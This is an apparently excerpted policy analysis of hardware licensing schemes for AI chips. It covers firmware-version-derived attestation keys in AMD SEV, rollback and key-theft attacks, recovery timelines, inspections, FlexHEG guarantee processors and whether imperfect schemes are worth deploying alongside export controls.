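### Keys that change with the firmware

An attacker who controls the firmware that writes a report can falsify even the version number in it. AMD had this problem with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which encrypts a cloud customer's virtual machine so that the cloud company can't read it. The customer asks for an attestation report before sending any secrets. The cloud company controls the machine and is also the suspected attacker, much like the owner of a licensed chip.

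In the original design, each processor had one attestation key for life, derived from a secret in its fuses:

key = KDF(chip secret)

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way calculation that turns one secret into another. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) found that AMD's first-generation EPYC server processors would accept any firmware AMD had signed, including old versions with a known flaw. They used that flaw to extract the keys of three processors.

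AMD had already fixed the flaw, but an attacker could reinstall the old firmware, extract the key, and keep using it. The key didn't depend on the firmware version, so the attacker could sign reports that appeared to come from a fully updated machine. They could also use the key to pass off a computer with no SEV protection as a protected one. Requiring a minimum version didn't help, because altered firmware could report any version number.

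AMD told the researchers that it could block the old firmware by revoking the key that had signed it. They checked ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Revocation would not have been enough, because any attestation keys already extracted would still have worked.

Buhren and colleagues proposed making the key depend on the firmware. Simplified, their formula is:

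key = KDF(chip secret, firmware version)

The permanent start-up code does this calculation and then blocks access to the chip secret. Firmware version 8 receives only the version 8 key, so an attacker who takes it over can't sign as version 9. The customer asks AMD for the certificate that matches the processor and the new version, and a signature from the old key fails verification against that certificate.

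AMD introduced a design of this kind in 2021 with SEV-SNP, a later form of SEV, on its third-generation EPYC processors. Powell's slides show that the version numbers of the boot loader, the security processor's operating system, the SEV firmware and the microcode all go into the key. Each certificate covers one physical processor combined with one set of firmware, according to *AMD Key Distribution Service*, a wiki page from the internet standards body IETF.

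Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the calculation works on the first of these processors, which AMD calls Milan. Version numbers for each component run from 0 to 255. The processor starts with the chip secret as the value for version 255 and hashes it repeatedly, one step for each lower version:

secret for version (v − 1) = hash(secret for version v)

Computing the version 9 secret takes 246 hashes, and computing the version 8 secret takes 247. Firmware at version 9 can therefore get the version 8 secret by hashing its own secret once more, but firmware at version 8 can't compute the version 9 secret, because nobody can feasibly reverse the hash.

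The one-way chain also allows a processor to sign as an older version, which is useful when a customer's software isn't ready for a new certificate. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes a command that lets the host computer set the version stated in the report. Under AMD's rules, the stated version can't exceed the committed minimum, so the host can only make a processor look older than it is.

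### What version-derived keys leave open

The new design lets a distant verifier detect old firmware but doesn't stop that firmware from starting. Detection is enough for a cloud customer, who can withhold data from a processor that can't prove it runs version 9.

The owner of a licensed chip already has the computing power that licensing is meant to protect, so an owner who reinstalls firmware with no license check can use the chip without proving anything to anyone. The issuer can use version-derived keys to determine which chips should get another license, but only a minimum firmware version enforced at start-up can keep a chip from running the old firmware.

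Shen and Qin used software alone to run their own code on outdated Milan firmware, then extracted the chip secret at the top of the chain. With it, they could forge a valid report for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) had already described how to derive valid keys for arbitrary versions, but that attack required physical interference with the processor.

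AMD disputes the importance of the new attack. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the attack's first stage as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that doesn't work on later firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the second stage in April 2026, AMD replied that its expert saw no need for action because the attack depended on the earlier flaw.

AMD's answer is fair for a processor that stays on current firmware. But according to Shen and Qin, Milan's permanent start-up code has no rollback protection, so anyone who controls the machine can reinstall the vulnerable release. The anti-rollback minimum in AMD's reports doesn't seem to apply to the first code that runs on this generation. In a licensing scheme, the attacker is the owner and chooses the firmware, so AMD's answer would not be good enough.

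A new firmware version can't repair the leak, because the attacker can compute the key for that version too, and the secret is in fuses that AMD can't rewrite. An issuer also couldn't tell from a report which processors had lost their secrets, so it might have to stop trusting remote reports from the whole generation. The published result covers only Milan. Most of the repairs that Shen and Qin propose would change the permanent code or the circuit, so they could protect only future processors.

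Somewhat like AMD's design, Nvidia's H100 derives its attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware should produce a different key. The attestation claims include a check that the firmware identity in the chip's certificate matches the report. This gives the issuer better evidence of what firmware is running, but it doesn't show whether the H100 would later start an older release.

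### Recovering in order

After someone finds a way around the license check, the issuer and the manufacturer need to take five steps. Taking them out of order can stop lawful chips from working or give licenses to chips that are still vulnerable to the attack.

Nobody is likely to notice that a chip has escaped the license check, because it still works normally. A chip that stops requesting licenses is suspicious, but it may also be broken or switched off, and a careful owner would keep requesting licenses to avoid suspicion. Petrie proposes a bounty for researchers who report flaws privately. Ideally, chipmakers would pay for it, which would give them a reason to get the design right.

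Recovering from a firmware flaw requires a patched release with a higher security version than the flawed one. Otherwise, no minimum version can accept the patched release and reject the flawed one. AMD's fixes don't always work this way. For a flaw AMD repaired in late 2025, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* tells customers to look for a particular bit in the attestation report, and notes that the boot loader's version number did not change in the Milan package. A verifier that knows about the bit can recognize the fix, but a minimum set on the boot loader's version would accept the package from before the fix as well as the one after it.

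**Raise the minimum version.** This should wait until the patch has proved stable.

**The issuer needs to replace any keys that leaked.** The patched firmware can include a new key for the issuer. If the chip's attestation key depends on the firmware version, the update changes that key too, but this only helps if the chip secret is safe. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) covers fetching certificates for new versions in advance, so an issuer could be ready before the first chip updates.

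After an attack, the issuer sends each chip a fresh nonce and signs a license only if the chip's report shows the patched firmware, the higher minimum, and an acceptable number of unused licenses. The issuer counts a missing report as a failure, since an owner whose chip can't produce a good one would prefer to send nothing.

Attestation may need a patch before it can show that the other steps have happened. After the flaw in its microcode signatures, AMD had to update the SEV firmware on some platforms before their attestation reports could show the repair. Once the operator had updated and restarted the machine, customers could confirm the fix remotely.

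### A patch on day 14

This example traces the timing of a recovery when licenses last 30 days and nobody holds spares. On day 0, the issuer learns that a bug in firmware version 8 lets an owner reset the record of used licenses. Four chips load new licenses that day. The manufacturer releases version 9 on day 14, and from then on the issuer signs licenses only for chips that prove they accept no firmware older than version 9.

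| Chip | Its state on day 14 | What happens on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Runs version 8, and its owner installs version 9 and raises the minimum on day 16 | It receives a new license and continues |
| B | Runs version 8 with an intact record, and its owner ignores the patch | It rejects its old licenses, has no new one, and halts |
| C | Runs version 8, and its owner already uses the bug | It accepts an old license and continues |
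| D | Runs version 7, which has no license check | It continues without a license |

Withholding licenses works on chip B, which still needs a new one, but has no effect on C, which can keep running on its old licenses indefinitely, or on D, which never needed any.

Chip B is most at risk during the 16 days between the patch and the end of its license. If B's owner works out the bug from the patch before day 30, B ends up in the same position as C. For a chip like A, whose owner updates promptly, the exposure ends on day 16.

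In a real data center, chips would start their licenses on different days. If the issuer kept signing 30-day licenses until the patch was ready on day 14, an unpatched chip that renewed that day would run until day 44. The issuer could instead switch to three-day licenses as soon as it learned of the bug. No unpatched chip with an intact record would then run past day 30, and almost half the chips would already be on short licenses by the day of the patch. But if each chip held one spare 30-day license, the last chip would run until day 60.

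Short licenses also have drawbacks. They use up fuses faster on chips that count licenses by burning fuses, and if the issuer suddenly cut the license term from 30 days to three, every owner would know that something was wrong.

Two weeks is also optimistic for a serious flaw. AMD took 83 days to fix the microcode flaw after Google reported it, and customers then had 48 days to apply the fix before disclosure, based on the dates in Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability*. With 30-day licenses, every lawful chip would have needed two or three renewals before a patch existed. The issuer would have had to choose between licensing chips with a known flaw and shutting down customers who had done nothing wrong.

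A good report after recovery doesn't show how much work the chip did without permission beforehand. If the owner of chip C installs version 9 on day 90 and raises the minimum, C is back under control and its report looks like A's.

### What an inspector can add

The issuer can't send a nonce directly to an air-gapped site, or to one whose link has failed. It can still sign licenses for the device IDs the owner reports, but the IDs don't show what firmware the chips are running. To check that, somebody has to carry the nonces in and the signed reports out, and an inspector is a more trustworthy courier than the owner's staff.

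An inspector can also find problems that remote reports don't show. A chip that is still computing a week after its last license should have expired has escaped the license check, even if its remote report shows nothing wrong. The inspector can also count the chips, and Petrie suggests that the issuer stop licensing any that are missing. He recommends unannounced visits to check for tampering, perhaps aided by tamper-evident packaging on future chips.

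Surprise matters for firmware too. With a day's notice, an owner could reinstall version 9 on every chip, and reports that lacked the minimum version would then look perfect. To test the minimum directly, an inspector could try to start an older signed release on a random sample of chips and confirm that they refuse it. If 5% of the chips at a large site still accepted old firmware, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of

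1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 1% did, the inspector would need to test about 300 for the same confidence. The test would take time and interrupt work, so it makes the most sense for processors whose reports are least trustworthy, such as those whose attestation secrets may have leaked.

Recovery can be slow even with regular visits. If an inspector brings patches and licenses to a disconnected site every 30 days, a patch released just after a visit won't be installed for almost a month. Inspectors also can only visit places they know about, so a smuggled cluster in an unregistered building will stop only if its chips still enforce their licenses.

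## Which defenses are needed together, and how far does one break spread?

A licensing scheme needs most of these defenses at once, because an owner will look for whichever one is missing. The defenses also depend on each other. For example, a license counter is useless if the chip runs old firmware that never reads it.

### One complete exchange

No published proposal contains exactly the following exchange, but almost every part comes from an existing design. The issuer first sends the chip a challenge, which is a nonce of the issuer's own. The chip replies with a request, and the issuer answers with a license:

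| Field | What the request tells the issuer | What the license tells the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | Which chip is asking | Which chip may run |
| Issuer's challenge | The report is new | (Not included) |
| Chip's nonce | What to copy into the license | This license answers the open request |
| License ID | The last one the chip used | The next one in the chip's sequence |
| Firmware version | The running version and the stored minimum | The lowest version that may use the license |
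| Usage allowance | How much is left | How much to add |
| Signature | Made with the chip's identity key | Made by two of three regulators |

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggested the version field in the license. Each signature covers all the fields. Each regulator's signing key has a certificate that limits the key to a range of license IDs.

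The chip then works in this order:

1. At start-up, permanent code checks the firmware's signatures and refuses any version below the stored minimum. The usage meter starts at zero.
2. The firmware generates a nonce, keeps it in working memory and sends the request.
3. When a license arrives, the firmware checks that two different regulators signed it, with keys whose certificates cover this license ID.
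4. It compares the device ID and the nonce with its own.
5. It checks that the license ID is larger than the last one used, though not by too much, and that the allowance is within a cap.
6. It compares the required firmware version with the running one. If the license requires a newer version, the chip refuses it and asks for an update.
7. If the required version is above the stored minimum, the firmware raises the minimum to match. It records the license ID, reads both values back and deletes the nonce.
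8. It adds the allowance to the meter and lets the chip compute.

Steps 3 to 6 change nothing on the chip, so a hacker who sends false licenses can't burn fuses or use up the open nonce. The version check comes before the minimum rises, so the chip can only raise its minimum to a version it is already running. Even a genuine license with a mistyped version number therefore can't lock the chip out of all existing firmware.

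The chip needs three kinds of storage for these defenses. The first holds the device ID, the identity key and the public keys at the top of the certificate chain, which never change. The second holds the minimum firmware version and the last used license ID, which can only increase. The third holds the nonce and the remaining allowance, which are lost when the power goes off, leaving the chip halted until it gets another license.

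### What returns when one defense is missing

Some of these defenses overlap, so removing one does not always reopen an attack completely:

| Defense removed | Attack that returns | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID in the license | The owner gets a license for a smuggled chip's nonce under an approved chip's name | The approved chip's signature on the request |
| Chip's nonce | The owner stockpiles licenses, or an intruder at the issuer collects years of them in one night | The range of license IDs each signing key may use |
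| License counter | A stolen pair of signing keys works indefinitely | Nothing, though the nonce still stops replay |
| Issuer's challenge | An old report passes as a current one | The license usually fails, because the chip has changed its nonce |
| Cap on the allowance | One license lasts for the life of the chip | Nothing |
| Reading stored values back | The owner blocks the write that raises the minimum version, and later downgrades | The next report, which shows the old minimum |
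| Minimum version at start-up | The owner installs firmware with no license check | Nothing |
| Required version in the license | The owner stays on a version with a known bug | The issuer can refuse chips that report that version |
| Second signature on licenses | One stolen key is enough to forge a license | The range of license IDs |
| Second signature on firmware | One stolen key removes every check made in firmware | Nothing |

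The nonce and the counter each stop replay, but a counter that burns a fuse for every license also limits what a thief can do with stolen signing keys. One month's keys can sign only a limited set of license numbers, and the thief eventually runs out. The chip could instead burn one fuse a month and accept any license from the current month or later, which would take only 60 fuses over five years. But a thief with one month's keys could then keep the chip's counter at that month forever by signing a new license for each new nonce.

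A firmware downgrade can undo defenses against replayed licenses and stolen keys. Suppose the fuses show that a chip has used 20 licenses. Old firmware can't lower that count, but it can still accept license 12 if a bug makes it skip checking the license number against the count. A downgrade can also make a chip trust a stolen issuer key again after newer firmware has replaced it, so the issuer hasn't finished revoking the key until the chip's minimum firmware version rises to exclude the versions that trust it.

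A thief with the manufacturer's firmware key can sign new firmware that ignores the device ID, the nonce, the counter and the allowance. Downgrade protection doesn't prevent this, because the thief can give the new firmware a high version number. All those checks run in the same program, so replacing it removes them all. If there is a 10% chance that someone gets such firmware onto the chips, the scheme has at least a 10% chance of failing, however many checks the original firmware contains.

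### Three places to put the license check

The checks could go into a chip's existing firmware, as in Petrie's 2024 design, or into thousands of fixed security blocks, as in the 2025 design. A third option, FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), puts them in a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the rest of the computer (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025). An enclosure around the processor and the chip detects tampering, erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. The tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

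The guarantee processor can see the data entering and leaving the AI chip, so it could enforce more than licenses. It might, for example, limit the total computing power that goes into training one model. For licensing alone, the three designs compare as follows:

| Attack or failure | Existing firmware | Fixed security blocks | Guarantee processor in an enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Depends on spare protected memory, or on nonces | Each block makes its own nonces | The designer can include protected memory and a clock |
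| License for the wrong chip | A fixed device ID stops it | The main version needs an added device ID | A fixed device ID stops it |
| Downgrade | Depends on the minimum version | There is no older version | Depends on the minimum version |
| Stolen firmware key | Removes every check | Doesn't unlock the blocks | May not be enough, if updates need several signatures |
| Stolen license key | An update can replace it | Chips trust it for life | An update can replace it |
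| Bug in the license check | An update can fix it | Permanent | An update can fix it |
| Physical attack | May need to defeat only one mechanism | Must defeat many separate circuits | Must defeat the enclosure, then one processor |

Firmware is by far the quickest to deploy, but it inherits the chip's existing weaknesses. FlexHEG lets the designer start from scratch. Petrie and Aarne want its processor to have secure boot with rollback protection, a good random number generator and a small protected memory that can detect changes to a larger, ordinary one. It would also have a reliable clock, so the chip could enforce expiry dates on stockpiled licenses. The design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it.

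Ansari objects that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much passing all the chip's data through it would slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider, as one response, using three processors from different manufacturers and letting two outvote the third. But they note that extra processors may give a saboteur more ways to stop the chip.

Ansari also doubts that Petrie's blocks leave enough room for protection against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from measurements such as power use. This concern applies to the blocks that share a secret with the issuer, but much less to the main version, which contains only a public key. Circuits that detect deliberate glitches would still take up space in every block, so the published estimate of 40,000 transistors may be too low.

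The enclosure is the least certain part of FlexHEG. Petrie and Aarne found four security devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. These products protect small cryptographic processors, but an enclosure for AI chips would have to let out far more heat and allow for repairs.

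Both hardware designs would also take years to come into wide use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to build FlexHEG into leading chips. Older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If work began in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between about September 2030 and late 2034. Adding the processor to existing servers would be faster, but an owner could more easily separate it from the AI chip.

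### A bug that nobody can patch

Attackers can't downgrade a fixed circuit, but nobody can repair it either. The choice between a fixed circuit and updatable firmware depends on how likely the circuit is to have a serious flaw, and on whether a patch would reach the chips that matter.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEG's guarantee processor could make owners install patches by blocking the AI chip unless it receives a firmware update, for example every three months. But an owner who had already used a bug to switch off the license check could switch off the update requirement too. Forced updates therefore work best when the manufacturer finds the bug before the owners do.

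Forced updates also create a political problem, because whoever controls them can change the rules. To limit that power, Petrie and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset" that the authorities could not revoke. Under these rules, a chip with an expired license might still be allowed to run in a small cluster, or to run AI models the authorities had approved as safe.

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the issuer couldn't reliably patch a security flaw in this fallback. An owner could let the license expire to enter the fallback mode and exploit the flaw there. The fallback should therefore be as simple as possible. Checking that a cluster is small requires checking every chip's connections to the outside world, which leaves plenty of room for error. Slowing the chip to 1% of its normal speed, as in RAND's scheme, is much simpler. In that mode, 10,000 chips would provide only about as much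 computing as 100 normal chips.

The license check seems simple enough to put into fixed logic, since it only has to verify signatures, compare a few numbers and count down. Reviewers could examine such a circuit thoroughly before manufacture, and an emergency public key would allow recovery if the usual signing key were lost or stolen. Rules about training runs or cluster sizes are likely to change, so they should stay in software. A chip could combine the two, so that a bug in the guarantee processor would not unlock the fixed blocks, but a fault in either part could then stop an honest owner's chip from working.

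### Ten person-years or one file

Suppose an owner has 10,000 smuggled chips and knows a physical attack that takes two hours of skilled work per chip:

10,000 × 2 hours = 20,000 hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is ten person-years, which a team of 20 could complete in six months. If the owner instead had a leaked signing key, a computer making 1,000 signatures a second could license all the chips in ten seconds.

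But ten person-years of work costs little compared with the chips. If skilled work costs $150 an hour, the whole job costs $3 million, or $300 per chip. That adds only 1% to the price of a $30,000 chip. Damage would probably cost more than labor. If the attack destroyed one chip in 20, the owner would lose 500 chips, worth $15 million in total. Having to repeat an attack on every chip therefore won't deter a rich buyer unless the attack is also slow, unreliable or easy to detect.

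Petrie's security blocks are meant to make it both slow and unreliable. With 1,000 blocks per chip and two hours for each block, one chip would take a full person-year and 10,000 chips would take 10,000. Even if each step succeeded 999 times out of 1,000, the chance of getting through all the blocks without a failure would be

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The owner might not have to defeat every block, since Petrie says in one place that an attacker must circumvent all of them and in another that they must disable the majority. Either way, this takes far more work than defeating a single check. Using many blocks doesn't protect against a stolen license key, which unlocks every block that accepts it.

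Physical attacks don't always have to be repeated. An attacker may need to open only one chip to obtain a secret or discover a flaw that works on the rest:

| Break | Work on the first chip | Work on each further chip | Which chips it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering one chip's circuits | Hours or more | The same again | Only the altered chip |
| Stealing enough license-signing keys | The theft | Signing a file | Every chip that trusts those keys |
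| Finding a bug in signed firmware | Perhaps months of research | Installing a file | Every chip that still accepts that version |
| Extracting a secret that all chips share | Laboratory work on one chip | Copying the secret | Every chip with that secret |
| Adding a back door during design or manufacture | Access to the supply chain | Almost none | The whole production run |

FlexHEG could have the same weakness if its tamper response only withholds firmware. In one version that Petrie and Aarne discuss, opening the enclosure destroys the key that decrypts the AI chip's firmware. Each enclosure has a different key, but an attacker who obtained one decrypted copy of the firmware could use it on every chip they had opened. A single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy. Permanently disabling the opened chip would avoid the problem.

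A designer should therefore ask what an attacker can reuse after the first success. Giving every chip a unique secret limits what an attacker gains by extracting one. Using different signing keys for different batches limits the damage from a stolen key, as long as the issuer stores the keys separately. A firmware bug is harder to contain, because most chips of one model run the same code.

### Which owners would it deter?

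Ansari divides attackers by ability. Commercial firms mostly look for logical flaws, such as weak secure boot or mistakes in the license check. Well-funded non-state groups can also attack some chips physically. States have specialized laboratories and may be able to compromise the supply chain.

CNAS's three settings (minimally, covertly and openly adversarial) instead depend on how much an attacker will spend and whether they mind being caught. A state could fall into any of the three. If it had signed a treaty and wanted to keep the benefits, it might behave like a covert smuggler, but if it had left the treaty, it could open its chips without hiding it.

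Putting the two scales together gives a rough idea of what each design might achieve, if it worked as described:

| Owner | Existing firmware | Fixed security blocks | Guarantee processor in an enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that expects inspections | Probably deters | Probably deters | Probably deters |
| Well-funded smuggler who wants to stay hidden | Weak deterrent | Could deter | Could deter, especially with inspections |
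| State that wants to stay hidden | Weak deterrent | Could deter, if the supply chain is sound | Could deter with inspections |
| State that doesn't care about discovery | Wouldn't deter | Uncertain | Early versions probably wouldn't deter |

These judgments concern untested designs and assume that no copied break is available. The main attacker Petrie considers for the block design is a secret non-state project with, for example, $1 billion to spend on unlocking at least 10,000 chips. The same break is more profitable when there are more locked chips to unlock. At 10,000 chips, the budget is $100,000 per chip, which is more than a $30,000 chip is worth. At 100,000 chips, it is $10,000 per chip, and the attack starts to look sensible.

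Ansari argues that imperfect protection is enough if it makes attacks more expensive than compliance for commercial and non-state attackers, and leaves evidence when a state attacks its own chips. This is a reasonable standard for physical tampering, though the evidence helps only if inspectors can reach the chips and the state cares what they find.

The standard works less well for breaks that can be copied. Ansari's tiers describe who could develop an attack, but someone with far less skill may be able to use it afterwards. The people who restored old iPhone software from Freeman's server didn't have to understand Apple's signatures. Similarly, a state laboratory might spend millions to find a firmware bug, and a small smuggler might later download the exploit, so an issuer can't assume that owners will only use attacks they could develop themselves.

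### What has anyone built or tested?

None of these proposals reports a working AI chip that checks licenses, a formal verification of a complete licensing protocol, or an independent attempt to break one. Ansari's April 2026 survey likewise classed hardware off-switches and the FlexHEG system as lacking working prototypes. Chipmakers may have done private work, but there is no public result from 2025 or 2026 that a regulator could rely on.

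Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use, which might help show what kind of work the chip is doing. They also report that the security code on some of Nvidia's small internal processors appears to have been formally verified, meaning mathematically proven to meet its specification. Neither result covers a license check. O'Gara and colleagues think proving every component secure against every kind of attack would probably be infeasible, but still worthwhile for the most critical components.

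The closest experiment concerns slowing a chip after its license expires. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran AI models. Some restrictions cut performance by as much as 80%, and the added circuits needed fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (one-bit storage cells). The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second.

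This suggests that slowing a chip down could be cheap, but the experiment did not include licenses. Ma and colleagues wanted to restrain a dangerous AI model and assumed that some other system would decide when to act. They also tested models in use, not in training. Reducing one on-chip memory made the models much slower at reading a prompt but hardly affected how fast they generated an answer, so a licensing scheme would need to combine several restrictions. An 80% cut in performance is also too small for licensing, because 10,000 chips would still do the work of 2,000.

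Developers could start testing the protocol without a new AI chip by running the whole exchange on a cheap programmable board, publishing the code and paying researchers to attack it. A formal check of the messages could also find design errors, such as a license that includes a nonce but doesn't identify a device. These tests would provide little evidence about physical security, but they would cover the attacks that are easiest to copy.

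### Is an imperfect scheme worth having?

The case for starting with a weak scheme is that it makes smuggled chips a worse investment. Suppose an unlocked chip is worth $30,000 and a locked one is worthless unless the lock is broken. If buyers think there is a 30% chance that someone will soon release a break they can copy, they should pay at most about $9,000 for a locked chip. The smuggler then loses at least about 70% of the revenue, even though the scheme might fail. Delay also helps, because if the break takes two years to appear, a chip with a useful life of three years has only one year left.

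Petrie adds that a firmware scheme would use much the same legal rules and approval process as a later hardware scheme. Regulators could gain experience while chipmakers developed stronger protection, and a flaw that appeared early would affect fewer chips.

The opposing case is that licensing can fail all at once. On the day someone published a break, most of the locked chips that smugglers had bought cheaply would regain much of their value. If governments were relying on licensing to halt AI development in an emergency, the break might appear just when they needed the halt, because chip owners would then have the strongest reason to use it. A patch would not restore control over chips that had already been freed from licensing.

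The damage from such a break depends on how far governments had loosened export controls because they trusted licensing. CNAS suggests rewarding chipmakers for better security with access to more export markets, including lower-risk customers in China. Suppose export controls alone would let 10,000 chips reach owners who shouldn't have them. If governments that trusted licensing allowed the sale of 100,000 chips to less trusted buyers, one copied break could unlock all of them, and export controls without licensing would have worked better.

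An imperfect scheme therefore seems worth adding to export controls and inspections, provided it doesn't burden lawful owners too much. But an untested scheme would be a poor reason to relax those controls. CNAS recommends that governments permit exports to riskier places only as the chips' security improves, while paid outside researchers look for flaws.
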